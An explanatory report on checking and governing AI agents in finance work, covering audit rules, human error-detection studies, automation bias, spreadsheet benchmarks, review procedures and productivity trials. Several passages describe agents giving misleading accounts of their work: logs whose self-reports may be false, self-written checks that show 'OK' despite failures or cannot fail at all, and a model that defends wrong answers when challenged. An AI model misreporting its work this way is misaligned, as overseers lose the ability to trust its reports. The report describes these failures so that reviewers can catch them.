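
### Records for an auditor

An auditor who finds an odd entry in the ledger needs to know where it came from. COSO suggests logging the instructions, outputs, model version and settings for important processes. The firm should also record which documents the agent read, what it changed and who approved the change. The ERP system or the harness should produce this log, because the agent's account may be false.

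An auditor can check an agent's decision by applying the firm's rules to the invoice and order the agent used. Rerunning the agent may not reproduce its work exactly, even with a complete log, because a model can give different answers to the same request. The check works only if the firm has kept the records as they were when the agent made the decision. If the log only links to a supplier record that somebody has since edited, the auditor can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or the details changed later.

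### What the rules require

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law from 2002, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The law doesn't mention AI, and managers remain responsible for the accounts when an AI agent prepares the entries.

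Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers can't describe their company's controls over financial reporting as effective if they find a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts would not be prevented or caught in time. Because the test is what could happen, an agent that can post large entries without any check may be a problem even if it has never made a mistake. Section 404 covers only financial reporting, so other rules apply if an agent discloses a patient's records or an employee's salary.

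Many companies use COSO's general framework, last revised in 2013, for the yearly assessment. COSO's AI guidance, released on 23 February 2026, explains how to apply that framework but isn't itself a legal requirement. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes the guidance as a roadmap that applies to all entities.

COSO's most practical distinction is whether managers rely on the AI as evidence that a control works. Suppose an agent matches ledger entries to invoices. If a manager approves the entries after looking only at the agent's output, the company is relying on the AI. The company needs to document the instructions, configuration and model version, explain how it chose the items it tested, and show how it resolved the exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching for all the entries or a sample and documents the review, COSO doesn't count this as reliance, and the company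 may need less evidence about the AI.

That seems generous when the sample is small. If an employee checks 25 of 1,000 matches, the other 975 still depend on the agent. Before using this approach, a company should ask its auditor how large the sample needs to be.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, offers less guidance on AI. The accounting news site Going Concern quotes a PCAOB staff document describing a research project on whether the growing use of technology calls for new guidance or changes to the standards. CalCPA, an accountants' association in California, points out that the board's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI and that auditors who use it have no formal safe harbour. They have to apply the existing standards, so they will want ordinary evidence that the company's controls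 work.

On 30 March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on using generative AI and agents in audits. The FRC's announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. It is for audit firms and doesn't cover how other companies, such as manufacturers, should run their payments.

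Much of the advice in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) would still suit a finance department. The guidance recommends defining which actions an agent may take, when it needs a person's permission and how it should stop safely after an error. It also warns that approval can fail if the person doesn't understand the task or trusts the machine too much. Requiring a treasury employee to click "approve" on a $600,000 payment file therefore does little good unless the employee knows what to check and has time to check it.

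The FRC also suggests that audit firms consider retesting a tool after an update that materially changes its performance. Companies should do the same for agents that post entries or prepare payments. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the company may end up using an agent it hasn't tested. The contract should require advance notice so that staff can rerun their tests before the new version has access to the ledger.

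## Checking automated work

Even reviewers who know what to check and have time to check it miss many errors. Firms can catch some of these errors with fixed rules, such as comparing totals, and with AI reviewers, but both methods also miss some.

### How many errors people find

In the usual experiment, researchers plant errors in a workbook and count how many the participants find. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a workbook with eight planted errors. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors. They then inspected the workbook again in groups of three, which raised the detection rate to 83%.

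The groups found no new errors; they only pooled what their members had already found, and one group lost an error in the process. This suggests that a firm can skip the meeting and just combine its reviewers' lists. If the three members of a group had each missed 37% of errors independently, pooling would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups caught fewer, which suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to find, so extra reviewers help less than this calculation predicts.

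*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) compared 13 professionals, mostly accountants, with 34 accounting and finance students.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
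| Spelling and other clerical errors | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals were also faster, taking 28 minutes on average compared with 36 for the students. An older experiment had found that experience made people faster at inspecting spreadsheets but no better at it. Bishop and McDaid point out that participants in the older experiment had rated their own expertise, which may explain the different result.

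People who looked at more cells corrected more errors, but some errors were missed even in cells that people had looked at. One formula tested spending against a limit of 7,000, although a note in the workbook gave the limit as 70,000. Nearly all the professionals inspected this cell exactly twice, yet only 38% corrected it, and none of them did so on the second visit. Among the students, 58% corrected it. Perhaps the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't stop to read the number.

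Another formula used the wrong figure from a different sheet. Of the professionals, 38% fixed it correctly, while 46% noticed the error but fixed it incorrectly. Someone therefore has to check the fixes too.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, by Aurigemma and Panko, avoided this problem by using 97 errors that students had made by accident while building income forecasts. Other students inspected the forecasts and found 56% of the errors. They caught 69% of the slips, such as typing the wrong cell address, but only 48% of the errors in which the builder had correctly carried out a wrong plan. The 48% rate is more worrying for AI work, because misread instructions and poor judgment caused most of the wrong answers from the strongest agents in MBABench-2.0.

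Reviewers miss more errors when they rush. Aurigemma and Panko cite research on software inspection in which error detection fell rapidly once inspectors read more than 100 to 200 lines of code an hour. If a formula takes as long to read as a line of code, a workbook with 2,000 different formulas takes 10 to 20 hours to read. This is roughly in line with practice at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Amsterdam, where checking a spreadsheet of moderate size typically took 25 to 75 hours. An agent can produce such a workbook in half an hour, and few managers will expect the review to take a week.

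### Whether people trust AI output too much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. One experiment it cites resembles back-office work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

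| Error in the suggested figure | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the rules for the task | 31% |

The rules were on the screen throughout, but applying them took some thought. In an accounts department, checking that an invoice total matches the page is like the first row of the table, and checking that the cost belongs in this year's accounts is more like the last.

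People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Participants who had to correct any figure they rejected let more wrong figures through, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A firm that mainly worries about missed errors could let reviewers flag a doubtful figure with one click and leave the correction for later.

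The experiment also varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, which did not affect the rest of the task. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience of a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, whereas a clerk might approve hundreds of correct invoices before meeting a wrong one.

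Beck and colleagues had no group that saw the same figures from a human source, so the experiment can't show how many errors people missed *because* the figures came from AI. The detection rates in the experiment look similar to those for human work. Conditions were also unusually favourable for catching errors, since four of the last seven figures were wrong and people had good reason to stay alert.

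People who build workbooks with AI may hardly check them. In *TableTalk* (2025), a user study of a spreadsheet agent, participants barely tested the formulas that the agent or a comparison tool wrote, and evaluators later found errors in the output of both. Some participants struggled to correct formulas because they didn't understand them. Inexperience may add to the problem, as Stanford GSB reported of junior accountants.

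### Why tidy work hides errors

People who build a workbook in a hurry often leave signs of carelessness, such as a misspelt heading, a column in a different font or a formula that doesn't match its neighbours. An accountant who notices these will check that part of the file more closely. An AI agent's workbook may be as neat where it is wrong as where it is right, so its appearance may not help a reviewer decide where to look.

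Suppose a row shows monthly purchasing costs of about $12,000, including $1,000 for delivery. A person who types each month's formula separately might forget delivery in June, and someone might notice the dip to $11,000. Excel can also flag a formula that differs from the ones beside it. If an agent leaves delivery out of all twelve months, there is no dip or inconsistent formula to notice, and the year's cost is $12,000 too low. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) similarly argues that AI may reduce small slips, such as typing mistakes, but can repeat a wrong formula consistently, and that users find it harder to inspect formulas they could create without understanding them.

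The agent's written explanation can make this worse. A formula labelled "Total purchasing cost, including delivery" may omit delivery, and a reviewer who reads the label first may think the formula includes it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent explanation may contain unsupported claims and that compulsory checking can become "ceremonial".

### Checks that follow fixed rules

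Once someone has set up a fixed-rule check, it tests the five-hundredth file of the day the same way as the first, without relying on anyone's attention. It costs almost nothing to run.

| Check | How it works | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | Compare the number of entries before and after | One entry missing and another duplicated |
| Control total | Add up the source before the agent starts, then compare the total of the output | Errors that cancel out; amounts in the wrong category |
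| Balance check | Test that debits equal credits, or that the opening balance plus the month's changes equals the closing balance | A wrong account or a wrong amount entered on both sides |
| Comparison with the original | List every cell whose value or formula has changed | Errors that were already there; errors in new cells |
| Recalculation from source | Work out the result again from the original records, without using the agent's formulas | A misunderstanding that both calculations share |

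The comparison with the original has to include formulas as well as displayed values, or it will miss any formulas the agent replaced with typed numbers.

Comparing totals is the most common of these checks, and it's easy to trust too much. If an agent copies four unpaid invoices from the ledger into a payment list and swaps two different amounts, the totals will still match even though two of the payments are wrong.

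| Invoice | Supplier | Ledger | Payment list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2291 | Safety equipment | $2,370 | $2,370 | $0 |
| 2292 | Acme Ltd | $1,840 | $4,180 | $2,340 |
| 2293 | Northgate Packaging | $4,180 | $1,840 | −$2,340 |
| 2294 | Warehouse rent | $6,500 | $6,500 | $0 |
| Total | | $14,890 | $14,890 | $0 |

Both lists have four rows and add up to $14,890. If the firm records the payments as they stand, debits will equal credits. A search for unfamiliar amounts would find nothing, because all four amounts are in the ledger. But the firm is about to overpay Acme by $2,340 and underpay Northgate by the same amount.

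The check that finds the swap compares the two lists invoice by invoice. With invoice numbers in column A and amounts in column C of both sheets, this formula gives the difference for the first invoice and can be copied down:

`=C2-XLOOKUP(A2, Ledger!$A$2:$A$5, Ledger!$C$2:$C$5)`

The firm then has to count the rows where the difference isn't zero, because the differences add up to zero for the same reason that the totals agreed. It should also run the comparison in the other direction, because a formula in the payment list can't detect an invoice missing from that list. If a clerk had already swapped the amounts in the ledger, the two lists would match, and the firm could find the mistake only by checking the invoices themselves.

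Firms can also buy programs that scan any workbook for suspicious cells, but the evidence is mixed. Aurigemma and Panko tested Excel's built-in error checker and a commercial program, Spreadsheet Professional, on their set of 97 accidental errors. Five students, who knew where the errors were, judged whether each program had usefully flagged each one, and they answered yes in five of 970 cases.

Yet in the audit of 50 working files by Powell and colleagues, software found about four-fifths of the recorded errors. It found many of them by mapping each sheet's structure, a method Aurigemma and Panko didn't test. They suspect that the auditors missed errors that software can't flag. If so, the software found a smaller share of all the errors.

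The kind of error probably explains much of the disagreement. In an experiment by Warren Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko describe, audit programs caught a number stored as text 82% of the time, and people caught it 15% of the time. For a formula with an incorrect range, the programs caught 9% and people caught 57%. So these programs are worth running, but a clean result is weak evidence that the formulas calculate the right thing.

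### SpreadsheetBench 2

A language model can read labels and instructions as well as formulas, so in principle it could find errors that a fixed rule can't. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes the most direct test of this. In 100 of its 321 tasks, an agent has to debug a workbook. The others involve building parts of financial models, filling in templates and making charts. On average, a task has 11.8 sheets and requires changes to 593.5 cells.

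For the debugging tasks, finance experts added ten types of error to correct workbooks, such as double counting, wrong signs and mismatched units. The agent isn't told where the errors are or what type they are. An AI judge grades the charts against a checklist. For everything else, the agent passes a task only if every cell in the finished workbook matches the correct version, including the cells it should have left alone.

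| Model | All tasks passed | Debugging tasks passed | Cells put right in debugging tasks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.89% | 12% | 50.38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.79% | 8% | 39.07% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.68% | 7% | 41.86% |

These scores date from 26 March 2026, according to the official leaderboard from Ma and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would very likely do much better.

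The researchers also tried four spreadsheet products, including ChatGPT for Excel, on 30 of the harder tasks. Claude for Excel scored highest, at 15.4%, and none of the four beat the leading models run in the researchers' own harness. Thirty tasks are too few to rank the products, and their makers have probably updated them since. Still, the result provides no evidence that working inside Excel makes an add-in better at spreadsheets.

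Debugging tasks are hard to pass because of how errors spread through a workbook. Suppose a wrong growth rate affects 400 cells and a wrong tax formula affects 20. An agent that repairs only the growth rate fixes 95% of the affected cells but fails the task. An agent that repairs both errors but also changes a correct formula fails too. The odds get worse with each extra error, as they do with each extra step in a workflow. If an agent has an 80% chance of making each repair, it repairs all five errors in a workbook only 33% of the time.

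People would also do badly under this rule. At the 72% rate of Bishop and McDaid's professionals, the chance of correcting all 42 errors would be about one in a million if each correction were independent. The 12% counts only complete repairs, so it shouldn't be compared with the roughly 60% of errors that people find. It also doesn't measure how many errors the model could have pointed out to an accountant, which is a safer and more useful job for an AI reviewer.

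When Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it was mainly because it hadn't inspected enough of the workbook or had changed the wrong cells. The models had the most trouble with formulas that show an error message such as #REF!, which means that a reference no longer works. These errors are the easiest to see, but to fix one, the agent has to work out what the lost reference used to be.

The models also differed in which errors they corrected well. Claude corrected 86.6% of the cells affected by wrong signs but only 40.3% of those affected by double counting. GPT-5.2 corrected 20.3% and 56.6%, respectively. These figures are rough because the 100 debugging tasks were spread over ten types of error, but they are a reason to have one company's model review another's work.

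AI reviewers probably do better when given a list of specific criteria, as the AI judge in MBABench-2.0 was. The prompt "Check that every cost on the assumptions sheet appears in the forecast" is likely to work better than "Check this workbook for errors".

### Checks that agents write for themselves

Many agents add a checks sheet to the workbooks they build, often with a cell at the top that reads "OK". The attempts that Poeltl and colleagues examined show how that cell can mislead. One workbook, by Grok 4.6, had this formula:

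`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

A summary cell uses COUNTIF to count how many of 24 check cells say "FAIL", and shows "OK" if none do. If 22 checks pass and the other two return #VALUE! errors, the summary still shows "OK" because COUNTIF ignores error values. Researchers found warning cells with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

The remedy is to count passes instead of failures. If all 24 cells should read "OK", this version reports a failure whenever one of them says anything else:

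`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=24,"OK","FAIL")`

A check can also work as written and still be useless. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls within that range, so the check would pass even if the company had just lost its main customer.

Both faults are hard to see from the summary cell, and they can easily occur alongside calculation errors, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will usually build its checks on the same misunderstanding. For example, an agent that counts everyone's pay twice can still pass its own check that payroll equals the sum of all payments. A useful check needs a figure from outside the workbook, such as last year's payroll in the ledger. The reviewer can also test the checks by introducing an error in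 a copy of the file, such as adding $1,000 to one payment. If the summary still reads "OK", the checks don't cover that payment.

A reviewer learns more from opening the source document than from asking the agent whether it is sure or having it explain its answer again. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of consultants described by MIT Sloan, the model responded to challenges by defending its answer harder instead of reconsidering it. The study used GPT-4 from 2023, and current models may respond differently.

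### A review procedure

The cheap checks should come first, because there is no point in paying an accountant to read a workbook that has lost 40 rows.

1. Before the agent starts, save the original file, record its row counts and control totals, and estimate what an unnoticed error could cost.
2. When the agent finishes, run the fixed-rule checks and compare the file with the original. Send it back if there is a difference that the agent can't trace to a document or to the instructions.
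3. Read the instructions again and work out one or two results by hand from the source records. Do this before reading the agent's explanation.
4. Change a few important inputs and see whether the right results move. Break something on purpose to test the workbook's own checks.
5. Ask a different company's model to list possible errors, with cell addresses, but not to repair them. A person then confirms or rejects each one.
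6. Have a person read the formulas, one section at a time and in sessions of no more than two hours. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet testing*, advises testing each module separately and then testing again as the modules are joined together.
7. Have further people do the same without seeing the first reviewer's list, and combine the lists.
8. Repeat the fixed-rule checks after every repair.

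Few files need all of this. The right amount of checking depends on the worst plausible loss.

| Worst plausible loss | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred dollars, easy to reverse | Sorting expenses for an internal summary | 1, 2 and 8, with a person checking a sample |
| Thousands of dollars | A monthly purchasing report or a supplier payment run | 1 to 5 and 8, with a person reading any new or changed formulas |
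| Hundreds of thousands or more, or hard to reverse | A valuation, a bid or a tax calculation | All eight, plus a separate calculation of the main result |

A firm can estimate when extra reviewers are worth the money. Suppose two more people each spend three hours on a workbook at $48 an hour, which costs $288. If they raise the detection rate from 63% to 83%, as in Panko's experiment, and 5% of such workbooks contain a serious error, they catch one more serious error per hundred workbooks. They pay for themselves if a serious error costs more than $28,800. If 20% of the agent's workbooks contain a serious error, the break-even point drops to $7,200.

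Separate reviews also make it possible to estimate how many errors remain, as Aurigemma and Panko mention. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the errors that the first one found. If that reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15 in total, and the two lists together contain 14 of them. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because people tend to miss the same errors. But if only 3 errors were on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of 40, with 21 still undetected. Having the agent start again would then make more sense than continuing to repair the file.

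## Measuring the gains across an organisation

Careful checking uses up part of the time AI saves, and more can disappear before the firm benefits. An accountant who finishes a report two hours early may spend the time on another report that nobody needs, or the report may wait just as long for approval. A firm therefore can't add up the minutes saved on each task and expect the total to appear in its output or profit.

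### Where the saved time goes

Suppose the factory's purchasing report takes six hours to prepare and one hour to check, then waits three working days for the finance director's approval. An agent cuts preparation to two hours, but checking now takes two hours. Staff time falls from seven hours to four. The time from start to approval falls by only about 10%, from roughly 3.9 working days to 3.5.

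Faster preparation can even make the wait longer. If the director can review 20 reports a week and staff now send 24, the backlog grows by four a week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 40 reports, and a new one waits two weeks for review.

Bacudo (2026), in *Finance teams face repeated budget rework at year-end*, reports activity data from customers of Datarails, which sells financial planning software. In the first half of November, 58% of teams with a locked budget or forecast reopened it. A typical round of review took about a week, including roughly four days of rework. If people spend most of those days waiting for comments or negotiating the numbers, a faster spreadsheet tool will barely shorten the round.

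The consultancy Bain, which surveyed 102 finance chiefs in 2026, describes finance teams that do the work twice by running AI forecasts alongside their existing planning process. Running both makes sense for a few months as a test, but if it continues, the AI has only added work.

A large saving on one step can be a small saving overall. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that an AI assistant cut the time workers needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. The share of customers who came back within three days hardly changed, so the assistant didn't seem to resolve more problems or create more repeat work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found an average saving of 11.8% on problem-solving and data analysis, but only 1.9% across all 156 types of task it examined. At 11.8%,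 an accountant who spends a quarter of the week on data analysis would save about 3% of the week.

Faster work may also be less accurate. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts after the data provider FactSet added an AI tool in December 2023. Reports that cited FactSet became richer and came out sooner, but the analysts' forecasts became less accurate on average, mainly among those with the most information to process. A firm that tracked only reports and deadlines would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of accuracy. The researchers couldn't see who had used the tool, but they suspect that it supplied information faster than busy analysts could check it.

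### Three answers from one trial

The UK's Department for Business and Trade gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), uses diaries in which licence holders recorded for a week how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

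The evaluators then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. Suppose four analyses each take one hour with Copilot and would have taken three without it. The average saving is two hours. If nobody would have done one of the four without Copilot, that analysis counts as one hour lost, and the average saving drops to 1.25 hours.

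| Task | Hours saved, as reported | After counting unused outputs as a loss | After counting extra tasks as a loss too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

For data analysis, the extra tasks made the biggest difference. The final figure of 0.6 hours is the best of the three measures of time, but it assigns no value to the extra analyses, some of which may have answered questions that staff had never had time to look into. A manager would need to know what people did with the results, which the diaries didn't measure.

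All three figures also depend on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken without Copilot. To test this, the evaluators watched a few staff complete set tasks, and a colleague scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Observed task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
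| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |

In Excel, Copilot users took 22% longer and made more mistakes than people working without it. This is weak evidence because only three people did the task with Copilot and three without, so one slow or inexperienced person could have changed the result. The sessions took place in early 2025, before Microsoft released its Excel agent, so they provide little evidence about today's tools. People in the diary study could also choose which analyses to give Copilot, whereas everyone in the observed sessions did the same task.

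Copilot users finished the PowerPoint task almost eight minutes sooner, but their slides were much less accurate. If somebody later spends ten minutes correcting the slides, the saving is gone, but the timing from the session would still include it. This problem doesn't depend on the software's age.

In about 40% of the data-analysis cases in the diaries, people said they spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot, and in about 13% they said they spent more. Less checking is a real saving if the output was reliable, but the scores in the Excel sessions give little reason to think it was.

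The evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement either. Some users said they had spent the time saved on more valuable work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

### A comparison group and its limits

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions ran a larger trial from October 2024 to March 2025, with 3,549 staff in its central offices. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 staff who had no licence. Because users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, the evaluators used regression to adjust for differences between the groups in grade, job, age, gender, health, interest in AI and experience with it.

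The headline result was a saving of 19 minutes a day, with a margin of error of about three minutes. The saving was 15 minutes for data analysis or coding, the second-lowest of the eight tasks in the survey, and 26 minutes for searching for information, the highest. In interviews, users said that Copilot did not handle complex data and charts well in Excel, though a few analysts found it useful for writing code. Some said that checking its output had cancelled out the time saved.

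The 19 minutes is the average saving across the eight tasks, not the total saving per person. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day. That total is hard to believe, since only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day.

The estimate also depends on the adjustment for interest in AI. It was 10 to 12 minutes before that adjustment and 19 after it. The evaluators suggest that people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so a comparison that ignores interest would hide some of the benefit. That's possible, but the survey asked people to recall their initial interest months after they started using Copilot, and someone who liked the tool may have remembered being keener than they were. The evaluators chose this adjustment in advance, so they didn't pick it to get a bigger number, but a plausible range would still include 10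 to 12 minutes.

Nobody measured errors in the work. Users rated their satisfaction with its quality half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale, but satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy.

### Trials with random allocation

The UK tax authority, HMRC, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random across different roles, so enthusiasts were no more likely than others to get one. According to Collab365's *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, HMRC estimated that participants saved 2% to 3% of their working week, or about an hour, after adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey.

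| UK trial | Comparison | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-government, 20,000 staff | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Staff without licences | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| HMRC | Licences allocated at random | About 12 minutes a day |

The first row comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), which ran in late 2024. HMRC's estimate is less than half as large, as one would expect if enthusiasts are more likely to volunteer and answer surveys. But the staff and questions also differed, and HMRC's participants still estimated their own savings.

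A larger trial measured time with Microsoft's usage records instead. Collab365's *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* describes an experiment that randomly assigned Copilot among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. Across everyone offered it, including those who never used it, the reduction was 1.4 hours. The lower figure is more relevant to a firm that pays for every licence.

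The study found no clear change in how many tasks people did. Workers spent less time working outside normal hours, so they may have kept some of the benefit as free time. That's a gain for the staff, but it won't show up in the accounts. The usage records also couldn't be used to measure the quality of the work.

These trials tested assistants that help with emails, meetings and documents, so they are poor guides to agents that build workbooks or prepare payments. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a Harvard Business School experiment registered for February 2026, is more relevant. It was designed to compare agents built by staff with local knowledge, a centrally developed agent and standard Copilot within one large company.

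*CoworkerBench* (2026) tests newer agents in a simulated office and had 33 people do some of the same tasks with an AI assistant. It compares these people with models working alone, so it doesn't measure how much time the assistant saved. Its results exclude seven simulated workdays on two tasks that nobody finished, because they needed bulk spreadsheet edits that people couldn't make in time. A firm running its own trial should report such failures, since a tool that fails on the longest spreadsheet jobs may look fast if the firm counts only finished work.

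### From hours to profit

Large organisations often report their savings as a total number of hours. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports that HMRC's pilot projected a saving of two million hours a year. HMRC planned to have 50,000 licences by 2026. If the projection covered all of them, the saving would be 40 hours a year per licence, or about 55 minutes a week. That is close to the result of the randomised trial, so the projection seems reasonable as an estimate of time saved.

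Turning the saved time into money is harder. Two million hours is the working time of roughly 1,200 full-time staff, but HMRC can't remove 55 minutes a week from each of 50,000 jobs. An organisation saves money only if it cuts overtime, hires fewer people or moves staff to work it would otherwise have paid for. Any count of hours saved also has to subtract the time spent correcting mistakes, including those that another department finds months later.

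The same problem arises on a smaller scale. If 40 office staff at the factory each save two hours a week, the 80 hours are worth about $177,000 over a 46-week year at $48 an hour, but the payroll stays the same unless something else changes. If the saving comes instead from one team of six that now processes its invoices in two-thirds of the time, the firm can move two of them to other work. Automating one process thoroughly is therefore more likely to affect profit than helping everybody write emails slightly faster.

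McKinsey's annual survey suggests that many firms haven't turned individual productivity gains into profit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. The second figure had hardly changed in a year, even though more firms were using AI widely. Just 14% of respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped reduce the workforce, less than half the share that had expected this a year earlier.

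The survey covered 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations, many of whom may not know what affects profit. The 37% figure is therefore based on opinions rather than audited accounts, and it doesn't show how large the typical effect was. Among respondents whose firms used AI in strategy and corporate finance, 31% reported lower costs in that function. A department can cut its costs without visibly changing a large company's profit.

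About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit. They were twice as likely as the others to say their firm had a set process for measuring AI's impact. Measurement may help firms drop projects that don't work, but the difference could also arise because firms that don't measure their gains have no basis for reporting them.

### Surveys of checking time

The most quoted figure on checking AI output comes from Datarails, a company with a product to sell. Its *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI* (2026) reports that finance teams spend 26% of their working week verifying or correcting AI output. According to *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026), Global Surveyz Research ran the survey for Datarails in July, among 270 finance leaders at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees. All of them already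 used AI.

In a 40-hour week, 26% is more than ten hours of checking, but the figure doesn't show whether AI saved time overall. A team that saves 15 hours and spends ten on checking still gains five. Finance staff also checked one another's work before they had AI, so only the extra checking should be counted against it. The respondents were estimating from memory, and Datarails benefits if finance leaders worry about unreliable general-purpose tools.

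In the same survey, 65% of respondents named confident AI answers based on the wrong data as their most common frustration, and 56% said colleagues had received materially different results from the same prompt and data. Only 3% were cutting full-time finance jobs because of AI.

FSN (2026) found that extra checking offset much of the time finance professionals saved. Errors may be becoming less common, though. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of finance chiefs citing errors and output problems fell from 80% in July to 35% in December. Better models and more experience could explain the fall, but so could less careful checking. People report only the errors they notice, so a survey can't separate these explanations.

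### A measurement plan

*Counting the Bandages* describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and approves it in six. The second analyst saves more time before the brief is released, so a fair measurement has to continue after release.

1. **Record a baseline.** Before introducing the tool, measure staff time, elapsed time, errors and rework for at least one full cycle. For month-end work, three months that include a quarter-end would be better. Neither UK department measured its staff before the trial.
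2. **Create a comparison group by chance.** For invoices, a script can send a random half to the agent. For reports, the firm can randomly choose which teams start first. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), Alibaba assigned 647 customer service workers by employee ID. Everyone offered the tool should stay in its group, even if they stop using it.
3. **Time the whole process.** Start when the documents arrive and stop when somebody uses the result. Record working time and waiting time separately, and include time spent on instructions, abandoned attempts and review by other departments. Staff who supervise an agent may also have less time for their other work, so measure that too.
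4. **Audit finished work from both groups.** The auditor shouldn't know which items involved AI. Auditing only the AI group would blame the tool for mistakes that people make as well.
5. **Track rework for several months.** Count corrected entries, recovered payments and reopened reports, and charge the hours to the original item, whoever did the work.
6. **Decide in advance what the saved time is for.** If the aim is a faster close, count the days to close. If it's lower costs, count overtime and temporary staff.

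Suppose the factory follows this plan for its supplier reports. Without AI, a report takes 90 minutes of staff time before release, and 2% of reports have an error that the audit finds. With AI, a report takes 60 minutes, and 5% have such an error. The factory can now calculate the limit on L, the average loss per uncaught error, from measured results instead of assumed detection rates. Dividing the 30 minutes saved per report by the 0.03 additional errors per report gives a limit of 1,000 minutes per error, or $800 at $48 an hour, before software costs.

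A small audit can miss a real increase in errors. If AI raised the error rate from 2% to 5%, the factory would expect two errors in 100 reports without AI and five in 100 with it, a difference that could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, it needs about 590 reports in each group. A firm with fewer reports can audit individual figures or entries, though errors in the same report may have a common cause and shouldn't count as fully independent.

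The firm should also compare total hours, because averaging the percentage changes can give the opposite answer. If AI lengthens a ten-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 300-minute task to 200, the average change is an 8% increase, but the total time falls by 31%. *Counting the Bandages* reanalysed a trial in which AI slowed software developers down by 19% or 24%, depending on how the same 246 tasks were summarised.

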